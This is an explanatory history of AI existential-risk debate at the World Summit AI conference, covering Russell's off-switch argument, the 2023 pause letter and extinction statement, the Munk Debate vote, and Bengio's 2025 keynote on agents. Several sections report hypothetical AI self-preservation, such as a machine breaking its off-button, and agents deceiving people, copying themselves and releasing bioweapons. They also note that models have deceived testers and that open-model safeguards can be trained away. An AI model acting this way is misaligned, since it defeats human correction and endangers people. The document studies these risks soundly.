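# AI existential risk and safety on the World Summit AI stage, 2017 to 2026

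## The conference and its treatment of AI risk before 2023

World Summit AI is a commercial conference on artificial intelligence that has run in Amsterdam every October since 2017, apart from an online edition in 2020. The events company InspiredMinds, which Sarah Porter founded, organises it along with sister events in Montréal, Doha and the United States. Most of the programme concerns AI in business. In 2019, for example, speakers from Boeing, Lego, Shell and Mars explained how their companies were using it. Speakers have also discussed the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Before extinction risk became a conference theme in 2023, this claim received little stage time, and most of the speakers whose comments on it survive thought it premature.

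### A trade event and its stage

The first edition drew over 2,000 people, according to an attendee's recap, openinnovation.eu's *11 Artificial Intelligence Eurekas for Organizations* (2017). Later attendance is harder to establish because most of the figures come from advertising. In March 2018 the organiser was promising 4,500 attendees and 140 speakers for that October (Financial IT, *The world's brightest brains in AI will gather in Amsterdam this October*, 2018), and by July it was promising more than 6,000 attendees. World Summit AI now claims over 10,000 attendees and 300 speakers on its home page, but the total for the whole decade on its anniversary page, *Celebrating 10 Years of Defining Artificial Intelligence*, is a little over 45,000 attendees. That averages about 4,500 a year, so 10,000 can hardly be the attendance at a typical edition.

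The organiser aims the conference at executives, heads of data and AI, engineers, investors and founders, as well as academics and students. *World Summit Ai Amsterdam 2019*, by two visitors to that year's edition, Jablonski and Schuering, gives the ticket price as €1,500 for two days of 20-minute talks and hour-long workshops, with no time allowed for walking between them. Twenty minutes is enough to present a product but tight for an argument about extinction that has several steps.

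Sponsors also help fund the conference. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, lists ING, Intel and IBM Watson among the conference's sponsors for 2017 and adds Accenture, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Deloitte for 2018.

Speakers reach the World Summit AI stage by at least three routes. Anyone can apply through a link on the organiser's speaker page, *Who's shaping the future of AI?*. The organiser also recruits speakers, and in a 2020 blog post it said that it actively sought people who would advance diversity and inclusion. Sponsors appear on the programme too. The software company SAS sponsored the 2019 edition and advertised a customer's talk there about SAS products. This does not prove that a sponsorship fee buys a slot, but it does mean that the stage is used partly for marketing.

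Billing needs to be treated with the same caution. The organiser calls its most prominent main-stage talks and panels "headliners". In the programme for the online edition, InspiredMinds!'s *Episode IV*, these included a talk on algorithmic bias by Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, but also a Huawei product expert's talk on the company's machine learning services and talks from Accenture and SAS. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, had the 40-minute closing slot but no label.

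The conference also advertises debate, but uses the word loosely. The 2020 programme has several panels but no staged debate in which named speakers argue opposite sides of a stated question. An undated Montréal session came closer, because World Summit AI framed it around whether government should intervene against big technology companies. No report has surfaced of a staged debate or an audience vote on extinction at the conference between 2017 and 2022.

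### Three positions on existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm short of extinction. Speakers at the summit who called AI dangerous have often meant this second kind of risk, such as a war fought with cheap autonomous weapons. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

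Speakers on the subject fall roughly into three camps. One camp, the risk advocates, argues that existential risk from AI is real enough to call for action now. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the main reason at a United Nations summit in Geneva, saying that people who build something more intelligent and powerful than themselves need to know how to control it. ITU's *How the responsible use of AI will determine its impact* records the remark.

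Capability sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to AI powerful enough to pose an existential risk. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun said in a lecture that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat, and that language models, which predict the next word, cannot plan or deal with physical surroundings. In 2026, after leaving Meta, he was still sceptical, mostly because of the models' limits in the physical world. He accepted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless with "real signals" such as video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

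Critics who focus on present harms argue that bias, exploitation and concentrated corporate power should take priority over extinction risk, because they are already hurting people and because talk of future superintelligence can distract from the companies responsible. They can hold this view without having any opinion on how capable AI will become.

The camps overlap. Marcus is a capability sceptic who also wants governments to steer the technology, because he does not trust companies working to quarterly targets to do it.

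### Russell's control argument and LeCun's answer

Russell's argument starts from ordinary engineering, in which designers give a system a fixed objective and the system searches for whatever actions best achieve it. The argument does not require a machine that hates people or becomes conscious.

Nobody can write down everything that people value, so any objective given to an AI system will leave something out. A system that optimises hard will give up any amount of an unlisted good for a small gain in a listed one. For example, if a system is told to minimise a city's traffic deaths and its objective doesn't include freedom of movement, its best plan may be to keep everyone at home.

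This hardly matters with a weak system, because someone notices and turns it off. A capable system can foresee being turned off, and it can achieve almost no goal while off, so it has a reason to resist correction even though no one programmed it to fear death. The 2017 recap by openinnovation.eu says bluntly that the first thing a machine fitted with an off-button does is break the button.

Russell's remedy is that the machine should aim to realise human values while remaining uncertain exactly what they are, and learn about them by asking people and watching what they do. Russell's group at Berkeley has studied the off-switch problem as a formal game, and a simplified example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4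 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and leaves the off switch within the owner's reach, the owner stops the bad plan and allows the good one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, so even a small loss from delay makes acting at once the better choice. The result also depends on the owner judging the plan correctly, which is a large assumption.

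There is no known account of a World Summit AI talk by LeCun, so his answer has to come from work outside the conference. Part of it appears in a September 2019 *Scientific American* article, in which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved one, and machines can be built without it. This argument works well against the robots of science fiction but is less effective against Russell's example, in which a machine guards its off switch only because it could not finish its job if it were turned off.

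The other part is a design that LeCun (2024) proposed in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, for systems that learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". Such a system would choose its actions by minimising a set of objectives, some describing the task and others acting as guardrails that the system cannot alter. In the same slides, LeCun rates current machine learning as very poor compared with human and animal learning, which implies that there is time to get the design right.

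Russell and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, since both think that safety depends on what goes into the objective. But people will also write the guardrails, and Russell's point about omission applies to guardrails as much as to tasks. The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers will find the gaps while systems are still weak enough to correct. LeCun's proposal looks reasonable if they will, but Russell is concerned about the first system whose gaps they don't find in time.

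### What speakers said, 2017 to 2019

LeCun and Russell both appear in the organiser's "Hall of Fame" of past speakers, which gives no dates. They are also billed together on an undated page from after the first edition, headed "Join the world's leading AI summit". But that page mixes names from the 2017 and 2018 line-ups, and Qwoted's speaker lists for those two years include neither man. The off-button argument in the 2017 recap is recognisably Russell's, but it is not attributed to a speaker, so someone else may have presented it. The same attendee's impression was of a general consensus that the singularity, the point at which AGI overtakes human intelligence, was still far off but getting closer.

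Judging by its line-up, the 2018 conference looks like the most serious early attempt to discuss long-term danger. The speakers included Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; and Amandeep Singh Gill, who chaired the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. What any of them said about existential risk is unknown.

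The April 2019 summit in Montréal is better documented. Synced's *Bengio and Marcus at World AI Summit in Montréal* (2019) reported 955 attendees from 38 countries and described two keynotes, given on consecutive days, about the limits of deep learning. Yoshua Bengio, who later became a leading advocate for reducing AI risk, argued that models "cheat" by relying on superficial statistical regularities and so fail on unfamiliar examples. Gary Marcus said that learning takes more than data and number-crunching, and showed pictures of his young daughter working out how to squeeze through the back of a chair. The article does not mention extinction in its account of either talk.

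The Amsterdam edition that October, held in nearby Zaandam, is the only edition before 2023 with a firm record of a named speaker arguing for control of AI. The advance publicity contained little about the subject. World Summit AI's *Brightest brains in AI gather at world's leading AI summit* (2019) advertised companies' lessons on return on investment, listed AGI among the discussion topics, and mentioned "responsible, safe and controlled AI" at the end.

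Two people who attended wrote about what Russell said. Justin Westcott, a technology executive at the public relations firm Edelman, heard him ask what happens if the field succeeds in making a machine more intelligent than people, and call for a halt and a "reboot" of the industry while there was still time to work out how to control such a machine. Jefferson (2019), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the international affairs institute Chatham House, quoted his central argument that if you give superintelligent machinery the wrong objective, "you lose and they win". Russell was an associate fellow at Chatham House, so the institute had some reason to feature him, but its account agrees with Westcott's.

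Russell spent much of his time on a nearer danger, autonomous weapons. He showed a campaign film about small weapons that select and kill people without supervision, and told the audience that a Turkish company was making drones with facial recognition for use against Kurdish forces in Syria. He said autonomous weapons could prove far worse than nuclear ones. In the terms above, this is mostly catastrophic risk. It requires only the integration of technologies that Russell said already existed, not superintelligence.

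Other speakers played down the threat from robots. Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's chief decision scientist, called robots "another kind of pet rock", and Marcus advised anyone under robot attack to close the door, climb some stairs or speak with a foreign accent in a loud room. Jefferson concluded that headlines about robot takeovers were "not based in reality yet".

These arguments did not answer Russell, because Marcus and Kozyrkov were describing the machines of 2019 and he was asking about machines that did not yet exist. A person could accept both views, and Westcott apparently did. He left convinced that the industry had so far built nothing more than better software, but he also called smarter-than-human machines a "seemingly inevitable future" that the industry was not taking seriously.

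### Oligopoly, hype and sentience, 2020 to 2022

The pandemic edition was held online and moved away from Russell's question. Ahead of it, the organiser interviewed Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who has written for years about machine morality. World Summit AI's *An Interview with Yale University Senior Advisor Wendell Wallach* (2020) opens with a question about his biggest fear about AI. He answered that it would merely "empower the AI oligopoly at the expense of humanity as a whole". He said he would use AI first to solve structural inequality, and he told businesses not to buy into the hype, to keep responsible humans in the loop and to counter bias. He listed lethal autonomous weapons among his concerns for humanity, as a threat to international security, but extinction and loss of control do not come up in the interview.

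The interview is a written questionnaire with one-line answers, so the absence of a topic proves little. But Wallach still feared the oligopoly two years later. According to the summary in Carnegie Council's *Fortune* (2022), Wallach (2022) asked in *The battle between autocracy and democracy has blinded us* whether the oligopoly's growing influence was making the old distinctions between forms of government irrelevant.

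Wallach's concerns fitted the 2020 programme. The organiser put him on a panel about who owns data. The programme also included Gebru's talk on bias, a panel on diversity, and an interview with Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, about the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*. No session title mentions superintelligence, control or extinction. In 2021 the summit returned to Amsterdam with an online broadcast. Its listing on GarysGuide led with Rumman Chowdhury, then head of machine learning ethics at Twitter, and also named the privacy specialist Ivana Bartoletti. At least on paper, critics of AI's present harms had taken over the part of the programme that dealt with danger.

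The organiser's blog announced that Erik Larson, a sceptic of AI capabilities who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, would join the Montréal edition, probably in spring 2022. The book argues that everyday human reasoning depends on leaps from scattered evidence to a plausible explanation, that current AI cannot make these leaps, and that no one knows how to program them. The announcement is undated in the World Summit AI list of posts, but it appears just after the 2021 Amsterdam notices and before those for autumn 2022.

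That October's Amsterdam programme included a session called "Fantasy and Fact: AI sentience and the dangers of hype", which the organiser advertised in Holland FinTech's *World AI Summit will gather the major players in Artificial intelligence*. In June the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and the summit's advertised speakers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google research executive who had written about his own conversations with it. Sentience is a separate question from existential risk, since Russell's machine can break its off-button without feeling anything. The session's title does show that the organiser saw the danger that year in people believing too much about AI. The press release does not list speakers for the session, and no account of the discussion has surfaced.

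## 2023: extinction risk becomes a conference theme

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the summit's session on sentience and hype. By the next summer, two public appeals had put extinction risk from AI in the news, and the organiser of World Summit AI was using both to sell tickets. The subject seems to have come up much less on stage. No known report describes anyone arguing for or against extinction risk at either 2023 edition, in Montréal or Amsterdam, or an audience voting on it.

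### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first appeal came at the end of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. The laboratories were to use the pause to work out protocols for making powerful systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, while other AI development could continue.

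More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Bengio, Russell, Marcus and Elon Musk. But the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that not all the real signatories agreed with the whole text.

"I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," Bengio wrote in an article excerpted in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*. He said he had changed his mind because the field had accelerated unexpectedly. At a press conference about the letter, he conceded that six months would not be long enough to find all the solutions. He wanted countries to discuss AI as they had discussed nuclear weapons.

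The second appeal came on 30 May from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. Russell signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and this time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person.

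People often mention the two documents together, but their demands were very different. Complying with the letter would have meant stopping a laboratory's most valuable work for half a year, whereas the head of a laboratory could sign the statement in May and go on training in June. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories had not explained what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible. The statement's brevity helped people who disagreed about all of these matters to sign together. The list of names is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers and executives took extinction seriously, but not that they agreed on what to do about it.

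Marcus signed the letter but not the statement. A few days later, he discussed extinction risk in an interview for the news agency AFP, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023). The interview took place in San Francisco, not on a World Summit AI stage. AFP did not quote him on why he had not signed the statement, but his view of the risk explains it well enough. He was not personally that worried about extinction, "at least for now", because nobody had described concretely how it would happen.

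Marcus did worry that companies were building systems they could not control very well. In the version that the Taipei Times (2023) carried, he described a scenario in which someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates, possibly as far as nuclear war. That is a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but Marcus did not call it an existential one. His more immediate fear was that cheap fake pictures and video would help liars win elections. He also asked why the executives who had signed were working on the technology at all if they really believed in an existential risk.

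### Bengio in Montréal

Bengio gave the first talk at the Montréal edition, which opened on 19 April 2023, three weeks after he signed the pause letter. The only account of the talk comes from Mila (2023), which had partnered with the conference to showcase nine of its professors. Bengio said that systems such as ChatGPT could not reason or adapt to new situations as a person can, and that his laboratory's latest work might help to build better models. He also called for better governance of AI. AI reasoning has since improved enough that by late 2026 models had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

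Mila did not mention extinction or the pause letter in its account of Bengio's talk. He may well have raised them, since the institute summarised the talk in one short paragraph and had its own research to promote. But the talk as summarised is close to the one he gave in the same city in 2019 on the limits of deep learning, with a request for governance added.

A list of what AI lacks can reassure a capability sceptic, because a machine that cannot reason is unlikely to outwit anyone. But someone who runs a laboratory trying to fill those gaps, and expects researchers to succeed soon, may see it as a list of the steps left before AI becomes dangerous. Bengio had moved from the first view towards the second within about a year, though someone in the audience who knew only the talk could easily have missed the change.

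The other Mila speakers kept to research and its uses. Joëlle Pineau argued for open science, and Mirco Ravanelli, who develops free software for speech recognition, wanted to prevent power over AI from becoming too concentrated. In the smaller technical sessions, Golnoosh Farnadi described the kinds of harm algorithms cause and how developers can make algorithms fairer.

### How Amsterdam sold the danger

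The organiser began advertising the October edition before the pause letter came out. World Summit AI's *Join the Revolution* (2023), posted on 22 March, discusses how ChatGPT works, how far it will scale and what it means commercially. According to the post, technology leaders came to the summit "to launch their latest AI products". The post contains nothing about existential risk. The first two headliners were Jamie Metzl, who writes about the future of healthcare, and the neuroscientist Divya Chander.

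The tone had changed by 11 May, seven weeks later, when the organiser announced the year's theme in World Summit AI's *AI on the Brink* (2023), a post whose full title continues "Shaping the Future of Humanity". The post also advertised a midnight deadline for the cheapest tickets. The speakers it previewed came from NASA, Uber, the games company Activision Blizzard and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority, among others, and included one AI ethicist, Renée Cummings.

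The event description then cited the pause letter. According to *World Summit AI in Amsterdam* (2023), on netherlandscanada.nl, the industry faces a seismic shift, and thousands of leading minds have called for a pause on all giant AI experiments "until we can fully comprehend the potential risks and consequences". This overstates the letter, whose signatories had asked for a pause of at least six months, and only for systems more powerful than GPT-4. A six-month pause would have ended before the conference opened. Qwoted's listing for the October 2024 edition has the same paragraphs, so they almost certainly came from the organiser, who was still presenting the letter as news a year and a half after its release.

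World Summit AI also cited the extinction statement in an undated preview that must be later than 30 May. It mentioned Hinton and Bengio only as signatories and promised "leading names in live keynote discussions". It asked whether generative AI really posed an existential threat to humanity, but did not say who would answer.

The sessions the preview described covered other topics. One headliner, Petr Kadlec, chief data scientist at the Saudi oil company Aramco, was to speak about how to get employees and customers to use the AI tools a company already has. Another was Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's Chinese business. A week after the extinction statement, the organiser promised in World Summit AI's *WSAI23 Headliner Revealed* (2023) that Lee would explain how the new systems would change search, advertising, finance and healthcare, and close with 20 predictions. The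 dangers in his abstract were fraud and the misuse of AI-generated information.

The preview also advertised a "hot debate" on regulation, prompted by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's bid to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation. A panel of industry experts was to discuss how companies could get through the rules, bring their products to market and monitor them afterwards. The organiser named no opposing sides, so this was not a staged debate in the sense used here. The organiser also took for granted that the products would go on sale, which the signatories of the pause letter wanted to delay.

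Interviews with speakers before the event had the same focus. World Summit AI (2023) asked Choy Yong Cong of Singapore's Economic Development Board about the critical challenges for responsible AI. He recommended a practical approach and described AI Verify, a Singaporean tool that lets developers check their systems against 11 international principles. Such a tool helps a bank check whether its lending model is fair, but it has little bearing on whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

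### What reached the Amsterdam stage

Accounts written after the event are scarce. The fullest, Publique's *WSAI 2023* (2023), reports over 80 talks in six streams, about 20 workshops and around 100 exhibitors. Speakers discussed the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, and participants in a workshop for the Dutch food banks suggested ideas such as donating devices to people who could not get online. Publique mentions concern about the speed of AI's progress as part of the year's theme but does not attribute an argument about it to any speaker. The other accounts are fragments, such as HvA's *World AI summit panel discussion* (2023), a Dutch university database entry which records that the researcher N. Piersma spoke on a panel on 11 October but does not give the subject.

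Qwoted's later selection of that year's speakers gives some idea of who was on stage. Besides Chander and Lee, it lists Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, and senior people from Nvidia, Stability AI and X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. Five of the six worked for companies that build or finance AI. The list doesn't include the best-known participants in that year's public argument over extinction, such as Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Marcus.

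No surviving record shows the organiser putting a risk advocate and a sceptic on stage to answer the question in the preview, even though the organiser had advertised it and many people were debating it elsewhere. There were over 80 talks, so somebody probably did discuss extinction, and a keynote or panel could have taken up the question without leaving a written record.

### The Munk Debate

One of those arguments was a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates are ticketed public events where the audience votes before and after. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist known for her doubts about how much AI systems understand. Each speaker had six minutes to open, and after rebuttals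 the four argued freely for about 40 minutes, twice the length of an ordinary World Summit AI talk.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) summarizes their positions. Von Wendt is a risk advocate who calls his own account heavily biased, and Bengio wrote in to correct one of his figures, but the outline of the positions is still clear.

The debaters differed first over how soon AI might exceed human abilities. Bengio said he had long thought this was far off, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he expected it in 5 to 20 years. Mitchell answered that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that people have always been afraid of new technology. LeCun, unlike Mitchell, thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important pieces were still missing.

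LeCun argued that engineers would make the machines docile and would not build unsafe AI. He also repeated his 2019 point that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which does not answer Russell's off-switch argument. Mitchell was confident for a different reason, arguing that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really wanted. One reader of von Wendt's summary thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed the obvious reply, that the machine might understand what people wanted and not care.

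They also disagreed about deliberate misuse. Bengio and Tegmark thought malicious people could use AI to cause an existential catastrophe. LeCun replied that the good side would have better AI, and Mitchell replied that AI would not make existing threats much worse. LeCun's argument holds if defence keeps up with attack, but it is weaker for threats such as an engineered disease, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

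Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is doing now. If so, that is a reason to discuss other things, but the motion could still be correct.

Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. If both figures cover the same period, the first is at least ten million times the second.

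### What an audience vote measures

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, 64% still supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, because the series gives victory to the side that gains support. The three-point shift was small for the series, whose previous audience had moved by 19 points on whether to distrust the mainstream media.

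Munk Debates (2023) later reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. In an audience of 1,000, support would have fallen from 670 people to 640. That could happen if 30 people switched to the opposition and nobody else moved, or if 200 switched to the opposition and 170 switched away from it, which would be 37% of the audience. From the totals alone, the share who switched could be anything from 3% to 69%.

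Even the net movement is doubtful. The voting system broke down at the end, and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Von Wendt, who saw an early result of 61% to 39%, noted that outsiders did not know how many people had replied. Different response rates could have produced the official result of 64% to 36% even if none of the 1,000 had changed their mind. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had answered the email, the count would have been 335 to 188, which gives those percentages. A gap of that size is quite plausible, because people whose side has had a good evening may well be keener to vote.

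Even a vote without these faults would measure only how one audience answered one question before and after hearing particular speakers. The Munk audience had bought tickets to a debate about AI and did not represent the public. The motion specified no probability or date, so a person who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. Opponents of the motion might have agreed with Mitchell that superhuman AI was remote or with LeCun that it was coming and controllable, and the count does not distinguish between these two groups. Presentation can also affect votes. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look like the moderate, though he called this highly speculative.

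A majority vote also cannot settle whether the danger is real, though it might carry more weight if the voters were experts who had examined the same evidence and mostly agreed. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus argued that this is not the case in AI. He wrote that a poll of 1,000 physicists in 1950 would have found that all of them considered nuclear weapons an existential threat, while ten leading AI researchers would give at least four different opinions about AI.

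Researchers in Amsterdam planned a vote of their own for 18 October 2023, a week after World Summit AI met in the same city. It was part of a two-day academic symposium on large language models under ELLIS (2023), a European network of AI researchers, and two partner networks. The organisers set out five questions in *A debate within the community* and promised to poll the audience before and after. Hinton and Marcus were to argue over whether language models understand language and whether anyone can make them reliable. Bengio was to speak on whether developers can control models or build guardrails into their training. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the extinction statement, and their names had helped to advertise World Summit AI, a trade event.

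None of the five questions mentions extinction. The closest are the one about guardrails and the one about whether to continue developing such models or suspend the work. Questions like these show where people disagree better than the Munk motion does, because they address single steps in the argument. A researcher who thinks guardrails will work has a reason to worry less about extinction, and a poll would show how many think so. The wording is flawed, though. Someone who believes that models understand language but will never be reliable has no good way to answer the question put to Hinton and Marcus. The organisers streamed the symposium on YouTube, but no results from either poll have surfaced.

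## 2024 to 2026: AGI, open models, corporate power and safeguards

Between 2024 and 2026, speakers at World Summit AI who discussed the dangers of AI talked mostly about who should control it. In April 2025, however, Bengio told the Montréal conference that AI agents could cause human extinction. No other edition has such a clear warning on record. The surviving records from Amsterdam in these years are mainly programmes and advertising, which often show what the organiser planned but not what speakers argued.

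### Open models and proliferation

At the Montréal edition on 24 and 25 April 2024, Bengio called for countries to harmonise their regulations "to avoid proliferation of dangerous kinds of" AGI, according to Mila's *7 Takeaways from the World Summit AI 2024*. He also wanted to make sure that no person, company or country could take advantage of AI "at the expense of the rest of us". Joëlle Pineau, then vice president of AI research at Meta, argued at the same event that an open approach "accelerates innovation because it leverages the power of a much larger community". They spoke in separate talks, and nothing suggests that either was replying to the other.

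Their arguments still conflict over open models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and publishing them lets anyone run, study and change the model. Outsiders can then find faults that the developer missed, and university researchers can test a model they could never afford to train. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models six days before the conference opened.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw or repair copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The reason for harmonising rules between countries is that one country's rules do not help much if another allows the release, since people everywhere can then download the model.

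Proliferation worries people because the chance of a disaster grows with the number of organisations that hold a dangerous system. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.5% with five organisations and 63% with 1,000. These figures assume that the organisations act independently and cannot protect one another. Supporters of open models dispute the second assumption, because more people with capable AI means more people who can detect and stop an attack.

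Pineau may well be right that openness speeds up innovation, but this does not answer Bengio's fear that AI was already advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Bengio's two aims are also hard to combine, because keeping AGI inside a few laboratories would prevent proliferation but give those laboratories the kind of power over everyone else that he wanted to rule out. He looked to international regulation, which depends on rival governments keeping to the rules, to solve both problems. Developers could compromise by publishing weights only up to some level of capability, but neither Pineau nor Bengio suggests a level in the remarks quoted here.

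The organiser also named Marcus and Roman Yampolskiy as speakers in GenAI Works' *About The world's leading AI summit for the Americas*. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who argues that nobody could control a superintelligent AI, but the listing does not include his topic. According to Brooks (2024), researchers linked to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR discussed on another panel how AI could serve communities that technology had ignored or hurt.

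The organiser promoted that October's Amsterdam summit by reusing its 2023 advertising about the pause letter. World Summit AI's *The world's leading AI summit* lists Thomas Wolf as a notable past speaker but gives no date or talk title. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, and according to his biography there, he wants to narrow the gap between academic and industrial laboratories. His case is similar to Pineau's.

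Two years later, the organiser was promoting open models largely as a way to save money. In August 2026 World Summit AI published an interview with Meryem Arik, whose company helps businesses run open models themselves. The interview did not mention proliferation. According to its introduction, a 5,000-person engineering team at Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months. The introduction also cited "a jolt of geopolitical risk" as a second reason for companies to rethink how they buy AI, as well as which model they choose.

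### Bengio's warning about agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, such as writing and running code or sending messages. Agents were a main theme in Montréal in April 2025, and Bengio gave the closing keynote about them over Zoom. World Summit AI's *SPEAKER PRESENTATIONS* lists the talk as "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?"

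BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* gives the fullest account. Bengio said that models still struggled with abstract reasoning and planning, but that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about 380 times in five years, enough to go from one hour of a skilled person's work to more than two months. Bengio expected AI to reach human level at programming within that time. The trend has held up well so far. It implies tasks of about seven hours by December 2026, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

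He then argued that agents might try to preserve themselves, for much the same reason Russell's machine guards its off switch, and might deceive people to do so. They could copy themselves to other computers and gain influence through social media and politics. In the worst case, they could release bioweapons to wipe out humanity once they no longer needed people. "All of these scenarios come because we build machines that are agents," he said.

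Copying software is easy, and models have deceived people in safety tests, but the final step in Bengio's argument is much more speculative. An AI system that did not need people would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without them. Someone who doubts that robots will soon be able to do this can accept most of his reasoning and still think extinction unlikely for now. However, a system that planned less carefully might attack before it could survive without people.

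Bengio's alternative was a "scientist AI" without goals or intentions of its own. It would help people with medical and climate research, and developers could later use it as a guardrail for agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk at a different event that month, Bengio (2025) described such systems as putting understanding ahead of goal-seeking. As a guardrail, the scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit. Because the scientist AI has no goals, it should have no reason to hide a danger.

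This depends on whether a system can predict the effects of a superhuman agent's plan well enough and still have no goals. It also depends on how people use the system. Anyone with access could ask the scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer, and ask again. This loop would make an agent out of a system that its designers had intended to be harmless. Bengio did not expect the design to be enough by itself and also called for regulation.

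He also warned that AI would concentrate economic power in a few countries. If the United States and China had the most powerful systems and Canada did not, he said, Canadian companies would probably lose out. A government that took this warning seriously would have a reason to build powerful AI faster, which fits badly with the rest of the talk.

The company speakers wanted to go faster. Bruce Stamm, formerly of Air Canada, told businesses to treat agents as "a leap of faith" and set aside the usual business case, according to BetaKit's *At World Summit AI, cautious tone of researchers drowned out*. Lewis Stott of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, later said that first movers would gain a competitive advantage. Aleksandra Faust, a research director at Google DeepMind, was more careful and recommended starting, under human supervision, with processes where a company could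 "afford to fail". That is good advice for introducing software at work, but it does not apply to Bengio's case, in which nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

Wallach, who had feared an AI oligopoly in 2020, said in Montréal that "as far as most of us are concerned, we don't need AGI", and that existing models could already help in fields such as medicine. If he is right, society could give up the most dangerous research without losing much. Other speakers raised bias, misinformation and weak regulation. BetaKit's reporter thought the companies' enthusiasm and Bengio's keynote overshadowed their measured warnings. This gives some support to the present-harms critics' complaint that talk of extinction crowds out everything else, although it is one reporter's impression of one event.

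### The plan for San Francisco

World Summit AI also planned an event in San Francisco for 18 and 19 June 2025, and promised more than 3,000 attendees. The planned programme treated existential risk more directly than any other in the series. It is unclear whether the event took place. In November 2026 the organiser's home page still listed San Francisco as a location, but without a date.

Russell was to open the second day with a 20-minute conversation called "How do we not destroy the world with AI". According to the abstract, it would cover "the existential risks posed by misaligned AI superintelligence" and how to redesign AI systems so that people keep control. Andrew Hessel, a synthetic biologist, was to give a main-stage keynote called "The Bioweapons Are Coming". A lawyer from OpenAI and a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security were to discuss global security, including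 AI-generated bioweapons and automated cyberattacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's frontier AI safety bills, was to argue that California should lead on AI policy.

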